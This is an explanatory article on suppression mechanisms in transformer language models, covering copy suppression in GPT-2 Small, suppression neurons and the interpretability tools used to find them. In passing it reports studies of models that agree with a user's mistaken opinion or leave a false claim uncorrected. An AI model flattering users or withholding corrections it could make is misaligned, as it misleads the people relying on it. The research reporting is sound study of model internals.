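# Suppression Mechanisms in Neural Networks and What They Hide from Interpretability

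## How a transformer forms an answer and what counts as suppressing one

Suppression mechanisms are parts of a trained neural network that lower the score of a possible output, or block information that would have raised it. Researchers have found many of them in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Much of this suppression is useful. For example, a model completing "All's fair in love and" has to avoid repeating "love". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a component of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. Lowering the score of "love" makes "war" more likely. The same kind of operation could also lower the score of a correct answer, and the model would then appear, from its output alone, to lack that answer.

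When a model fails to give an answer, the answer may have been missing, or something in the network may have suppressed it. Most tests of language models cannot distinguish these cases because they are output-based evaluations, which measure what a model knows or can do only by its text or by the probabilities it assigns to tokens (the words and word fragments it processes).

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, showed that a plain accuracy score can hide how many facts a model has encoded but fails to recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the answer. It counted as known only if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played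 its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly. When the models could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12%.

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent. But the study examined only outputs, so its category of recall failure would include both facts that the question never triggered and facts that the network retrieved and then suppressed. Some answers are also marked wrong because of how they are written. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts) and incorrectly afterwards, according to an exact-match grader. In 77.3% of cases the problem was the answer's format or wordiness, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90%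 of the 300.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this process that most later work on suppression uses. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added.

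Information in the residual stream persists unless a later component deletes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that each neuron tends to cancel what it detects. They called this "memory management", since the stream has limited room and deleting information frees space. Subtraction is thus an ordinary operation in a transformer, and a component that performs it need not be involved in withholding an answer.

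Each layer has two blocks. The first is an attention block, with several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another through two separate computations. The first, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each available position and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. The second, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes. It uses a fixed matrix to transform the content of the attended position into a vector, which the head adds to the residual stream at the current position. Because the two circuits are separable, a head can attend strongly to the word "love" and write a vector that makes "love" less likely. A map of a head's attention therefore does not show whether the head promotes or suppresses what it attends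 to.

The second block is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. A suppression neuron is one whose output vector points away from the directions that represent a certain set of tokens, so it lowers the scores of those tokens whenever it is active.

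After the last layer comes the output layer, or unembedding. It compares the final vector with one direction for each token in the vocabulary and produces one raw score per token, the logit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, decomposed this step for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, a model from Meta. In slightly simplified notation:

logits = W · LayerNorm(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₅₇)

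Here W is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and each r is the vector that one component contributed at the last token position. The 1,057 components are the original token vector, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLP blocks. Because the components are summed, an analyst can calculate how much each one added to or subtracted from the logit of a given token. The rescaling complicates this slightly because its size depends on the whole sum, so analysts usually hold it fixed at its value from the original run.

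### From logits to probabilities

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

Lowering one token's logit raises the probability of every other token if their logits stay the same, because the probabilities must sum to one. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens might have logits of 5, 4 and 3, with the right answer first. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a component lowers the first logit by 2, the logits become 3, 4 and 3, and the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second and third tokens more than double in probability, although their logits haven't changed. In the same way, "war" becomes more likely when a head lowers the logit for "love", and a wrong answer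 would become more likely if a head lowered the logit for the right one.

A token can also lose probability without anything lowering its logit. If the logits are again 5, 4 and 3 and the second rises by 2, the first token's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.26, although its own logit is still 5. If both rivals rise by 2, the logits are 5, 6 and 5, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, the same as when the right answer's logit fell by 2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities alone cannot show whether the answer's logit fell or its competitors' logits rose.

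Many experiments report a logit difference, the right answer's logit minus that of one rival, which shrinks whether the answer's logit falls or the rival's rises. To claim suppression, an analyst therefore has to report the answer's own logit and what it fell relative to, such as the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's output probabilities.

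### The instruments

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make at that layer if nothing more were added to the residual stream. If the right answer ranks first at layer 20 but fiftieth at the end, the layers after 20 changed the ranking, and an analyst can look for the cause there.

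The lens is approximate. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a token that ranks highest at a middle layer may not survive the later ones, while information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens also barely works in the early layers of some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. That paper's tuned lens adds a small learned correction for each layer, which gives readable predictions earlier.

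Direct logit attribution applies the same reading to a single component's output instead of the whole stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, defines it for a layer, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) extends it to individual heads and neurons, and to the share of a head's output that comes from each earlier token. A negative value means only that the component lowers the token's logit, not that it causes an error. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used the technique on a model that fills in Sudoku-style grids. It found heads that lower the logit of any digit already present in their row, column or box and raise the logits of the missing digits, so suppression helps the model reach the right answer. The method measures only a component's direct effect on the output and misses any effect the component has by changing the input to later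 ones.

Ablation tests whether a component causes an effect. The experimenter removes the component's output, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and observes what changes. In the grid model, replacing the output of a head that handles columns 4 to 6 with its average shifted the target logits by about 1.43, against −0.17 for control logits. If ablating a component raises the right answer's score, that is good evidence that the component was suppressing it. The size of the effect is less reliable. McDougall and colleagues point out that "backup" heads can take over the work of an ablated head, a form of self-repair, which can make an important component look unimportant. They also warn that a search for components that help with a task may overlook the negative ones.

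Two other methods, activation steering and probing, work on the residual stream as a whole. In activation steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs, often the average difference between the model's states on two kinds of prompt. If the answer changes, that direction can influence the output, but the model may not use it without the intervention. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from internal states. Most claims of hidden knowledge rely on probes. A model has hidden knowledge if a function of its internal states ranks answers correctly more often than any score taken from its output. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the internal states, but not whether any later layer uses it.

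### Four explanations for a missing answer

A transformer can fail to rank the right answer first in four ways. The table illustrates them with the three-token example, and every row ends in the same probabilities: 0.21 for the right answer, and 0.58 and 0.21 for its rivals.

| Explanation | What happens inside | Final logits, right answer first | Suppression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never computed | No component produces the answer anywhere | 3, 4, 3 | No |
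| Not carried | The answer arises at an earlier position or layer but does not reach the place where the output forms | 3, 4, 3 | Only if a component blocks the transfer |
| Pushed down | The answer's logit climbs to 5, then a later component subtracts 2 | 3, 4, 3 | Yes |
| Outscored | The answer's logit climbs to 5 and stays there, while its rivals climb to 6 and 5 | 5, 6, 5 | No |

Even an evaluator with access to the raw logits could not tell the first three rows apart, because a final logit of 3 does not show whether it was 5 earlier in the network. Evidence from inside the model has to establish whether the right answer was present, whether something actively pushed it down, and whether this happened late in the network. Published cases exist for each row of the table, but few of them establish all three.

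Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, divided factual errors on prompts like "The capital city of France is" by whether the right answer appeared in the model's intermediate layers. They applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject and checked whether the right answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer. If it did not, they classed the error as a failure to retrieve the knowledge, which corresponds to "never computed". These failures made up 22.1% of the errors in Llama-2, 30.2% in Pythia and 67.3% in GPT-J. In the remaining errors, the answer reached the top 1%, but the attention heads in higher layers failed to select it from other facts about the same subject.

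These shares are rough. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, which is a generous standard for counting an answer as retrieved. The larger group also mixes the other three explanations, since a head may fail to pick out an answer because it never attended to it, because something lowered the answer's score, or because a better-known associate of the subject scored higher.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) offers a clearer candidate for "not carried". It studies models that carry out a routine task without correcting a false claim in the request. The models represented the claim almost identically whether or not they went on to correct it (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), but their attention to it differed. In the uncorrected cases, attention to the claim was about 0.6 times as strong as in the corrected cases in the early layers, and was 2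 to 2.3 times as strong only in late layers, after the course of the response was set. The paper calls this suppression. Under the definition used here, it qualifies only if some component directed attention away from the claim, and the drop could equally have occurred because the task instructions attracted more attention.

*Forbidden Facts* is a useful example of an answer being "pushed down" because the experimenters caused the suppression themselves. They told Llama-2 not to say a certain word, then asked a question whose answer was that word. The dataset contained only facts that the model could otherwise state. Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding an irrelevant word.

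The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives no such instruction. Probes could read the right count from the model's internal states, but its later layers moved away from that count. The paper traces the effect almost entirely to the final MLP block, which removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability mass. However, it measures the gap in probability between wrong and right answers, and as the softmax example shows, that gap widens whether the last block raises a wrong count's score or lowers the right one's. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the right answer loses probability late in the model than that the late layers directly lower its score.

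*Failure by Interference* (2025) describes errors of the "outscored" kind in models that must close the right number of parentheses in code. Some heads and neurons reliably promoted the correct token, while others promoted tokens largely indiscriminately. The model erred when the unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones, even though the reliable ones could still be raising the correct token's logit.

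A large model that gives a wrong answer despite having better information did not necessarily form the right answer first and override it late. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested for a late override in models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It used the logit lens to compare, layer by layer, trials in which the model agreed with trials in which it correctly disagreed. A late override should make the gap between them peak in the middle layers and then shrink, but in Llama-3.1-70B the gap grew all the way to the final layer.

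## Attention heads that push down copied words

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) maps how GPT-2 Small performs a simple language task called indirect object identification, and reports two attention heads that reliably lower the score, or logit, of the right answer. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which the right next word is "Mary". The right name appears once and the wrong name twice. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

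Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, use that information at the end of the sentence to turn later heads' attention away from "John". This suppresses the wrong name by blocking information, since it stops later heads from copying the name but doesn't lower its logit directly. Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

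To find out which heads act directly on the output, the researchers took one head at a time and replaced its direct contribution with the one it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply when they replaced a name mover but rose when they replaced either of two other heads, so those two normally lower the right answer's score relative to the wrong one. They are L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), counting from zero in GPT-2 Small's 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers call them negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but their output lowers the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers passed 1,000 names through each head's OV circuit and flipped the sign of the result, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

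With the model's other attention heads neutralised, the circuit of 26 heads produced a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing either of the two negative heads hardly changed this (3.13 or 3.27), but removing both raised it to 4.07. Each head seems to compensate when the other is removed, a case of self-repair.

Wang and colleagues also tested the negative name movers on a task without names or grammar. They gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so that in the second half the right next token is always a copy of an earlier one. Many models solve this with induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. The negative name movers lowered that token's score. Heads that do this, called anti-induction heads by McDougall and colleagues, also exist in larger models. McDougall and colleagues scored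 every head in several models on both tasks and found that heads that were strongly negative on one tended to be strongly negative on the other. L10H7 was the most negative of GPT-2 Small's heads on both.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads "hedge" by making the model less confident, which limits the penalty when it is wrong. This left open which tokens the heads would suppress on ordinary text and what would trigger them.

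### The mechanism in L10H7

McDougall and colleagues answered both questions for L10H7 in 2023. Their explanation, copy suppression, has three steps. On "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war", they are:

1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love" at the final position, the word "and". The logit lens shows "love" as a likely next word there.
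2. **Attention.** The residual stream at "and" now contains the direction for "love". L10H7 builds its query from this stream, the query matches the key at the earlier "love", and the head attends to that position.
3. **Suppression.** The OV circuit turns the content of that position into a vector that points away from the output direction for "love". The head adds this vector to the stream at "and", and the logit of "love" falls.

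This explains the earlier puzzle. In the names task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary", a word already in the sentence, which triggers its suppression. On repeated random tokens, the induction heads do the same for the next token. In both tasks, the copied word happens to be correct. McDougall and colleagues tested the link by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from a sentence with other names. L10H7 and L11H10 had favoured "Mary" before the replacement, but afterwards they attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John".

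*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) supports this reading. The paper first identified L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that suppress the correct prediction. It then replaced the heads' outputs with averages that carried no information about which country the prompt named. The results suggested that the heads mainly lower the score of the country's name, which appears in the prompt, and have little direct effect on the other token whose probability the study tracked.

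McDougall and colleagues measured how often L10H7 behaves like this on ordinary text, using OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that removing the head harmed most, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely next tokens just before the head, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sample qualified. In one case, from a text about easily guessed Adobe passwords, the head lowered the logit for a second "Adobe" where the correct next word was "passwords".

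The sample contains only cases in which the head helped a lot, so it can't show what the head does the rest of the time. The researchers examined the head's weights to find that out.

### Evidence from two weight matrices

A head's weights are fixed after training, so an analyst can calculate what it would do with every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. McDougall and colleagues built two tables this way, each with a row and a column for every one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens:

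output table = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

attention table = W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and W_OV and W_QK are the matrices of the head's OV and QK circuits. The last factor represents a token in the text by its input vector (a row of the embedding matrix W_E) after the first MLP has processed it. The researchers used this vector instead of the raw one because later parts of GPT-2 Small mostly rely on the processed one. When they deleted the raw vector from the residual stream after the first MLP, the model's loss (its average prediction error) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

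Each column of the output table lists how much every token's logit would change if L10H7 attended only to one particular token, and the diagonal entry is that token's effect on its own logit. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5%.

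The prediction held on real text. When L10H7 gave a word more than 10% of its attention, that word was among the ten tokens it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. The head also suppresses close variants of the word. In 42% of cases the attended word was in the top ten but not first, and in 90% of those the most suppressed token was a variant, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". The tokens it suppresses least are mostly function words, including "of", "the" and "in".

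Each row of the attention table stands for a token that the model is currently predicting, and each column stands for a token in the text. Each entry is the attention score that the pair would produce. Copy suppression requires the head to attend to "love" more than to any other token when the model is predicting "love", so the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true for 95.72% of tokens.

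L10H7 compares a predicted word with the words already in the text. The strong diagonal alone doesn't show this, because a head that only looked for earlier copies of the *current* word could also produce one. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them on the way out, so the vector for predicting "love" is also the input vector for "love". McDougall and colleagues tested this simpler explanation by replacing W_U in the attention table with MLP₀(W_E), so that both sides represented words in the text. If L10H7 were matching words with themselves, the diagonal should have become at least as strong, but it became much weaker. For L3H0, a head that does look for repeated words, the diagonal became stronger.

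### How much of the head this explains

The tables describe idealised inputs, with one token predicted and one token attended to. To measure how much of the head's real effect the mechanism covers, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that deletes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. It has two parts:

- **A restriction on output.** The head's output at a position is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token it attends to. The ablation keeps only the part of each vector that lies along that token's own output direction, and only if it lowers the token's logit.
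- **A restriction on attention.** The ablation keeps contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranks as the likeliest next words. It replaces all other contributions with their averages.

The researchers compared this with a baseline that replaces the head's whole direct effect with its average. For both they measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original probability distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the ablation, then

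KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens i of pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The share of the head's effect that the mechanism explains is

effect explained = 1 − (average KL with only copy suppression kept) / (average KL with the head averaged out)

For example, if averaging out the head moved the predictions by 0.1 and keeping only copy suppression moved them by 0.0231, the share would be 1 − 0.231, or 76.9%. That was the share measured on OpenWebText. For the 1% of predictions on which the head mattered most, the share was 88.1%.

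The figure depends a good deal on what the ablation keeps and how the researchers measured the result:

| Version | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Restriction on output only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Restriction on attention only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
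| Attention recalculated from the predicted words alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a fitted correction for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

The 45% is low partly because the loss and the KL divergence are sensitive to different things. If the right word is very improbable, a head can change its probability severalfold, which affects the loss but barely moves the KL divergence. L10H7's 76.9% was the highest score, but many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on the same kind of test, so a head can score fairly well without being a copy suppressor.

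Most of the loss in the main result comes from restricting the output to the effect on the exact word attended to. This discards at least some of the suppression of variants, such as "prison" for "prisons".

The gap is larger in the last two rows. In the main ablation, the head's attention weights still come from the original run, and the restriction only filters them. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the directions of the predicted words, they recovered just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. So something else in the residual stream also guides L10H7's attention. In the names task, it comes from the same name mover heads that raise "Mary", but the researchers don't know what it represents. They can predict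 which word the head will lower if it acts, but not exactly when or how strongly it will act.

### Calibration and the reasons such heads form

A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a word a probability of 80%. McDougall and colleagues measured overconfidence on a scale where 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means the model is always certain. Most heads in GPT-2 Small increase overconfidence, but L10H7 reduces it more than any other head. They report that removing L10H7's direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that lowers confidence should make the model more confident. A clearer result is that L10H7 spreads out the model's probabilities, while most heads concentrate them.

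These results give some support to the old "hedging" guess, but they don't show that training produced the head for this purpose. McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which they call speculative.

One explanation is that the heads form to reduce overconfidence. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. Raising a word from 98% to 99% lowers the penalty by about 0.01 if the word is right, but raises it by about 0.69 if the word is wrong, because the probability left for all other words is halved. A head that restrains very confident predictions could therefore lower the average penalty. The calibration results fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the head had formed for another reason and reduced overconfidence as a side effect.

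Another explanation is that the heads form to **correct naive copying**. Most words are more likely to appear in a text if they have appeared in it already, so early layers may learn to predict repeats too readily, as with "love and love". Function words are an exception, because an earlier "of" is little help in predicting whether the next word is "of", and L10H7 suppresses them least. This evidence is weakened by the fact that function words also tend to have short output vectors in GPT-2 Small, so they would be suppressed less under the other two explanations too.

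The remaining explanation is that negative heads could cancel a model's tendency to repeat the current word. This tendency arises when a model uses the same matrix for input and output, because a token's input vector then also raises that token's own score. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, which all share the matrix. But they also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models that doesn't share it. Sharing the matrix may therefore strengthen these heads, but it isn't necessary for them to form. Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, might have encouraged heads that compensate for one another, but it isn't necessary either, because Pythia was trained without it.

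Later work gives the copying explanation the most support, though not in every model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied the names task in Pythia at different points during training and found heads that copied the repeated, wrong name before the model had a strong head to suppress it. But in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), tiny models trained to sort lists developed copy-suppressing heads in the same layer as the copying heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output or respond to a mistake in it. It seemed to make small adjustments to what the dominant copying head wrote. The same pattern of weights can evidently arise without the prediction and later correction seen with L10H7.

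### Copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues did only limited tests on models other than GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and has about 124 million parameters. In GPT-2 Medium, they calculated the attention table for every head, and the two heads that stood out were among the three most negative in the names task. They describe the evidence from Pythia as weaker and say they don't have a detailed account of the mechanism in either model.

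The heads don't necessarily make the right answer less likely in these models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found one active negative head, head 1 in layer 19, in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the names task. Like the others, it lowers whatever it attends to, but the results suggested that it may lower "John", the wrong name, without interfering with the heads that raise "Mary".

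*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports copy suppression heads in the circuits of Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, where they improve performance on this task. Both names are already strong predictions when the residual stream reaches these heads, which lower the prediction for the more frequent name, "John". Dahiya and Blondin also found a head that lowers the repeated name in the fully trained Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. So the same kind of head makes GPT-2 Small slightly worse at this task and Pythia better, depending on which copied word it acts on.

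In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied a variant of the output table to six models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. They tested each head for 20 relations, such as copying a name or mapping a country to its capital, and for a suppressive version of each, such as lowering the capital's score when the head attends to the country. Between 20% and 36% of the heads they could classify implemented at least one suppressive relation. Their method also identified the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small.

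This makes it likely that suppressive heads are common in models hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 Small, but it doesn't establish that those heads perform copy suppression. A head counted if it showed a relation for only 15% of word pairs, and many of the relations have nothing to do with copying. More importantly, the method covers only what a head writes, not where it attends, so it can't show whether a prediction of the word triggers the suppression.

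*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair negates the first, so the model should abandon its original answer. On 1,540 pairs, the authors reset the outputs of five selected heads to their values without the negation. This closed 21.4% of the gap that the negation had opened between the original answer and the alternative, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%.

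One of the five heads looks similar to L10H7. Resetting only what it took from the answer's own tokens in the prompt made the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative about 3% less probable. So the head had been using a word in the prompt to lower that word's score. But the trigger was a negation, and the study didn't test whether the head suppresses copied words in general. This behavior may be related to copy suppression, or it may be a separate mechanism with a similar last step.

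### What the weights can show

A major advantage of weight analysis is that it covers every token at once. A researcher who tests a head only on sentences about names may conclude that it exists to handle names, as the label "negative name mover" implies. The output table shows that names are only one case of what L10H7 does.

But a table predicts behaviour only as well as its idealised inputs match the real ones. On predictions where L10H7 mattered most, McDougall and colleagues replaced the real vector for an attended word with the simplified one from their tables. The head's attention to the word had averaged 0.21, and the replacement lowered it by a median of 0.09. Elhelo and Geva found that the agreement between we ​ights and behaviour also varies by task. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, their weight-based scores for name copying had a correlation of 0.95 with what the heads wrote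 when the model ran. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when they made each head attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

Neither table contains information about whether a word is true. L10H7 acts on words that the model predicts and that already appear in the text, and on average this helps, because many such predictions are wrong. But McDougall and colleagues found that the head made almost as many predictions worse as it improved, and they saw the same in most of the other late heads. Some of the worsened predictions will be cases like "Mary", where the copied word was the right one.

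In the names task, the right answer, "Mary", is already present in the model when heads in the last two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers push it down. They don't conceal it, because they don't lower it enough to change the model's first choice. Copy suppression acts only on words that appeared earlier in the prompt, which also limits what it could hide. It could lower a model's score on a test where the prompt contains the right answer, such as a reading passage or a multiple-choice question. If someone asks for the capital of Australia without mentioning Canberra, the head has no earlier "Canberra" to attend to, so a failure to answer must have another cause.

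## Where in the network and when in training suppression appears

Copy suppression occurs in a few attention heads and affects only words already in the prompt. The neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks can lower the score of any token in the vocabulary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) sorted the neurons of several models by their effect on token scores and found that neurons that mainly lower scores were most common in the last few layers.

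### Sorting neurons by their effect on the vocabulary

Multiplying a neuron's output vector, w, by the unembedding matrix, W_U, gives one number for each token:

effect on the vocabulary = W_U · w

Each number is the amount by which the neuron changes that token's logit per unit of activation, if no later layer reads its output and the final rescaling stays fixed. Like the output table for L10H7, the calculation needs only the weights. But it gives about 50,000 numbers for each of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues summarised the shape of each list with two statistics. If z is a token's distance from the average effect, in standard deviations, then

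skew = average of z³

kurtosis = average of z⁴

Kurtosis is high if a few tokens have extreme values and the rest are close to the average. Skew is positive if the extreme values are mostly above the average and negative if they are mostly below it. For example, suppose a suppression neuron lowers the logits of 500 tokens out of 50,000 by 1 and leaves the others alone. Its kurtosis is about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve, and its skew is about −9.8. A prediction neuron that raises the same 500 logits by 1 has the same kurtosis but a skew of about +9.8. If a neuron raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, both statistics are low, but the variance of its effects is about 100 times larger. Gurnee and colleagues call this a partition neuron.

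GPT-2 Medium has clear examples of all three types of neuron. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and one prediction neuron raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050. One partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't.

The researchers compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that a Stanford group had trained from different random starting points. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, which might have produced this pattern, but the results were largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate matrices.

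Suppression neurons also fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year such as 1970. Gurnee and colleagues suggest these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons, some promoting and some suppressing, act on the same set of tokens, and their separate estimates might add up to a better calibrated one. On this account, a suppression neuron often lowers the logit of the right answer while other neurons raise it. The survey shows the direction of each neuron's effect, but not their combined effect on a particular prompt.

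### Stages of processing

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) applied the same classification to 11 models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and Microsoft's Phi series of small models. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the network and peaked about 85% of the way through the layers. Suppression neurons were densest in the final layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons. In the Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, at least three times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

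Lad and colleagues use these counts to support a hypothesis that transformers process text in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | Location | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention stays close to the current token, and deleting the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering | Early to middle layers | Build up information about meaning and context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
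| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn that information into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons multiply, and the logit lens moves quickly towards the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove information that is no longer needed and adjust the final probabilities | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

The evidence for the last stage is mostly circumstantial. Prediction neurons become less common after about 90% of the layers, yet the logit lens predictions keep getting closer to the final output, and in some models they do so faster. Something else must be contributing, and suppression neurons are common in those layers. But this is a correlation between two curves across layers, averaged over a million tokens of text.

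The name "sharpening" also fits only some of the models. In several Pythia models, the entropy of the logit lens prediction rises in the final layers, meaning that the probabilities become more evenly spread and the model becomes less certain. Lad and colleagues point out that suppression neurons could have either effect, because suppressing the top token makes a prediction less certain and suppressing its competitors makes it more certain. If the top token is correct, only suppressing that token works against the right answer, and counting neurons doesn't show which kind of suppression is happening.

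A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the idea that suppression neurons respond to plausible tokens. Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 32 neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. The activation of a neuron that suppresses "ing" can therefore be a good sign that "ing" comes next.

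In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) extended the count to looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing an output. They found that prediction and suppression neurons tend to follow the same pattern across the layers of these models as in ordinary ones. Most of the looped models have closing layers that run only once, and these tend to hold both kinds of neuron. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, has no such layers. It runs its whole stack of 24 layers four times, so any suppression neuron in its last layer acts at the end of each pass.

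In a looped model, a late layer is not necessarily late in the computation. The logit lens shows that the early layers of Ouro's later loops turn a nearly finished prediction back into a less finished form, which later layers refine again. A neuron's label can't reflect this because it is based on the neuron's weights, which are the same in every loop. Blayney and colleagues therefore treat the counts as secondary and rely mainly on measures that depend on the input, such as how widely attention spreads over the text. By that measure, each loop resembled a full pass through a comparable ordinary model in three of four looped models, with average correlations of 0.89 for a converted Llama model, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. In the fourth, Huginn-0125, the average correlation was −0.24.

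### Entropy neurons

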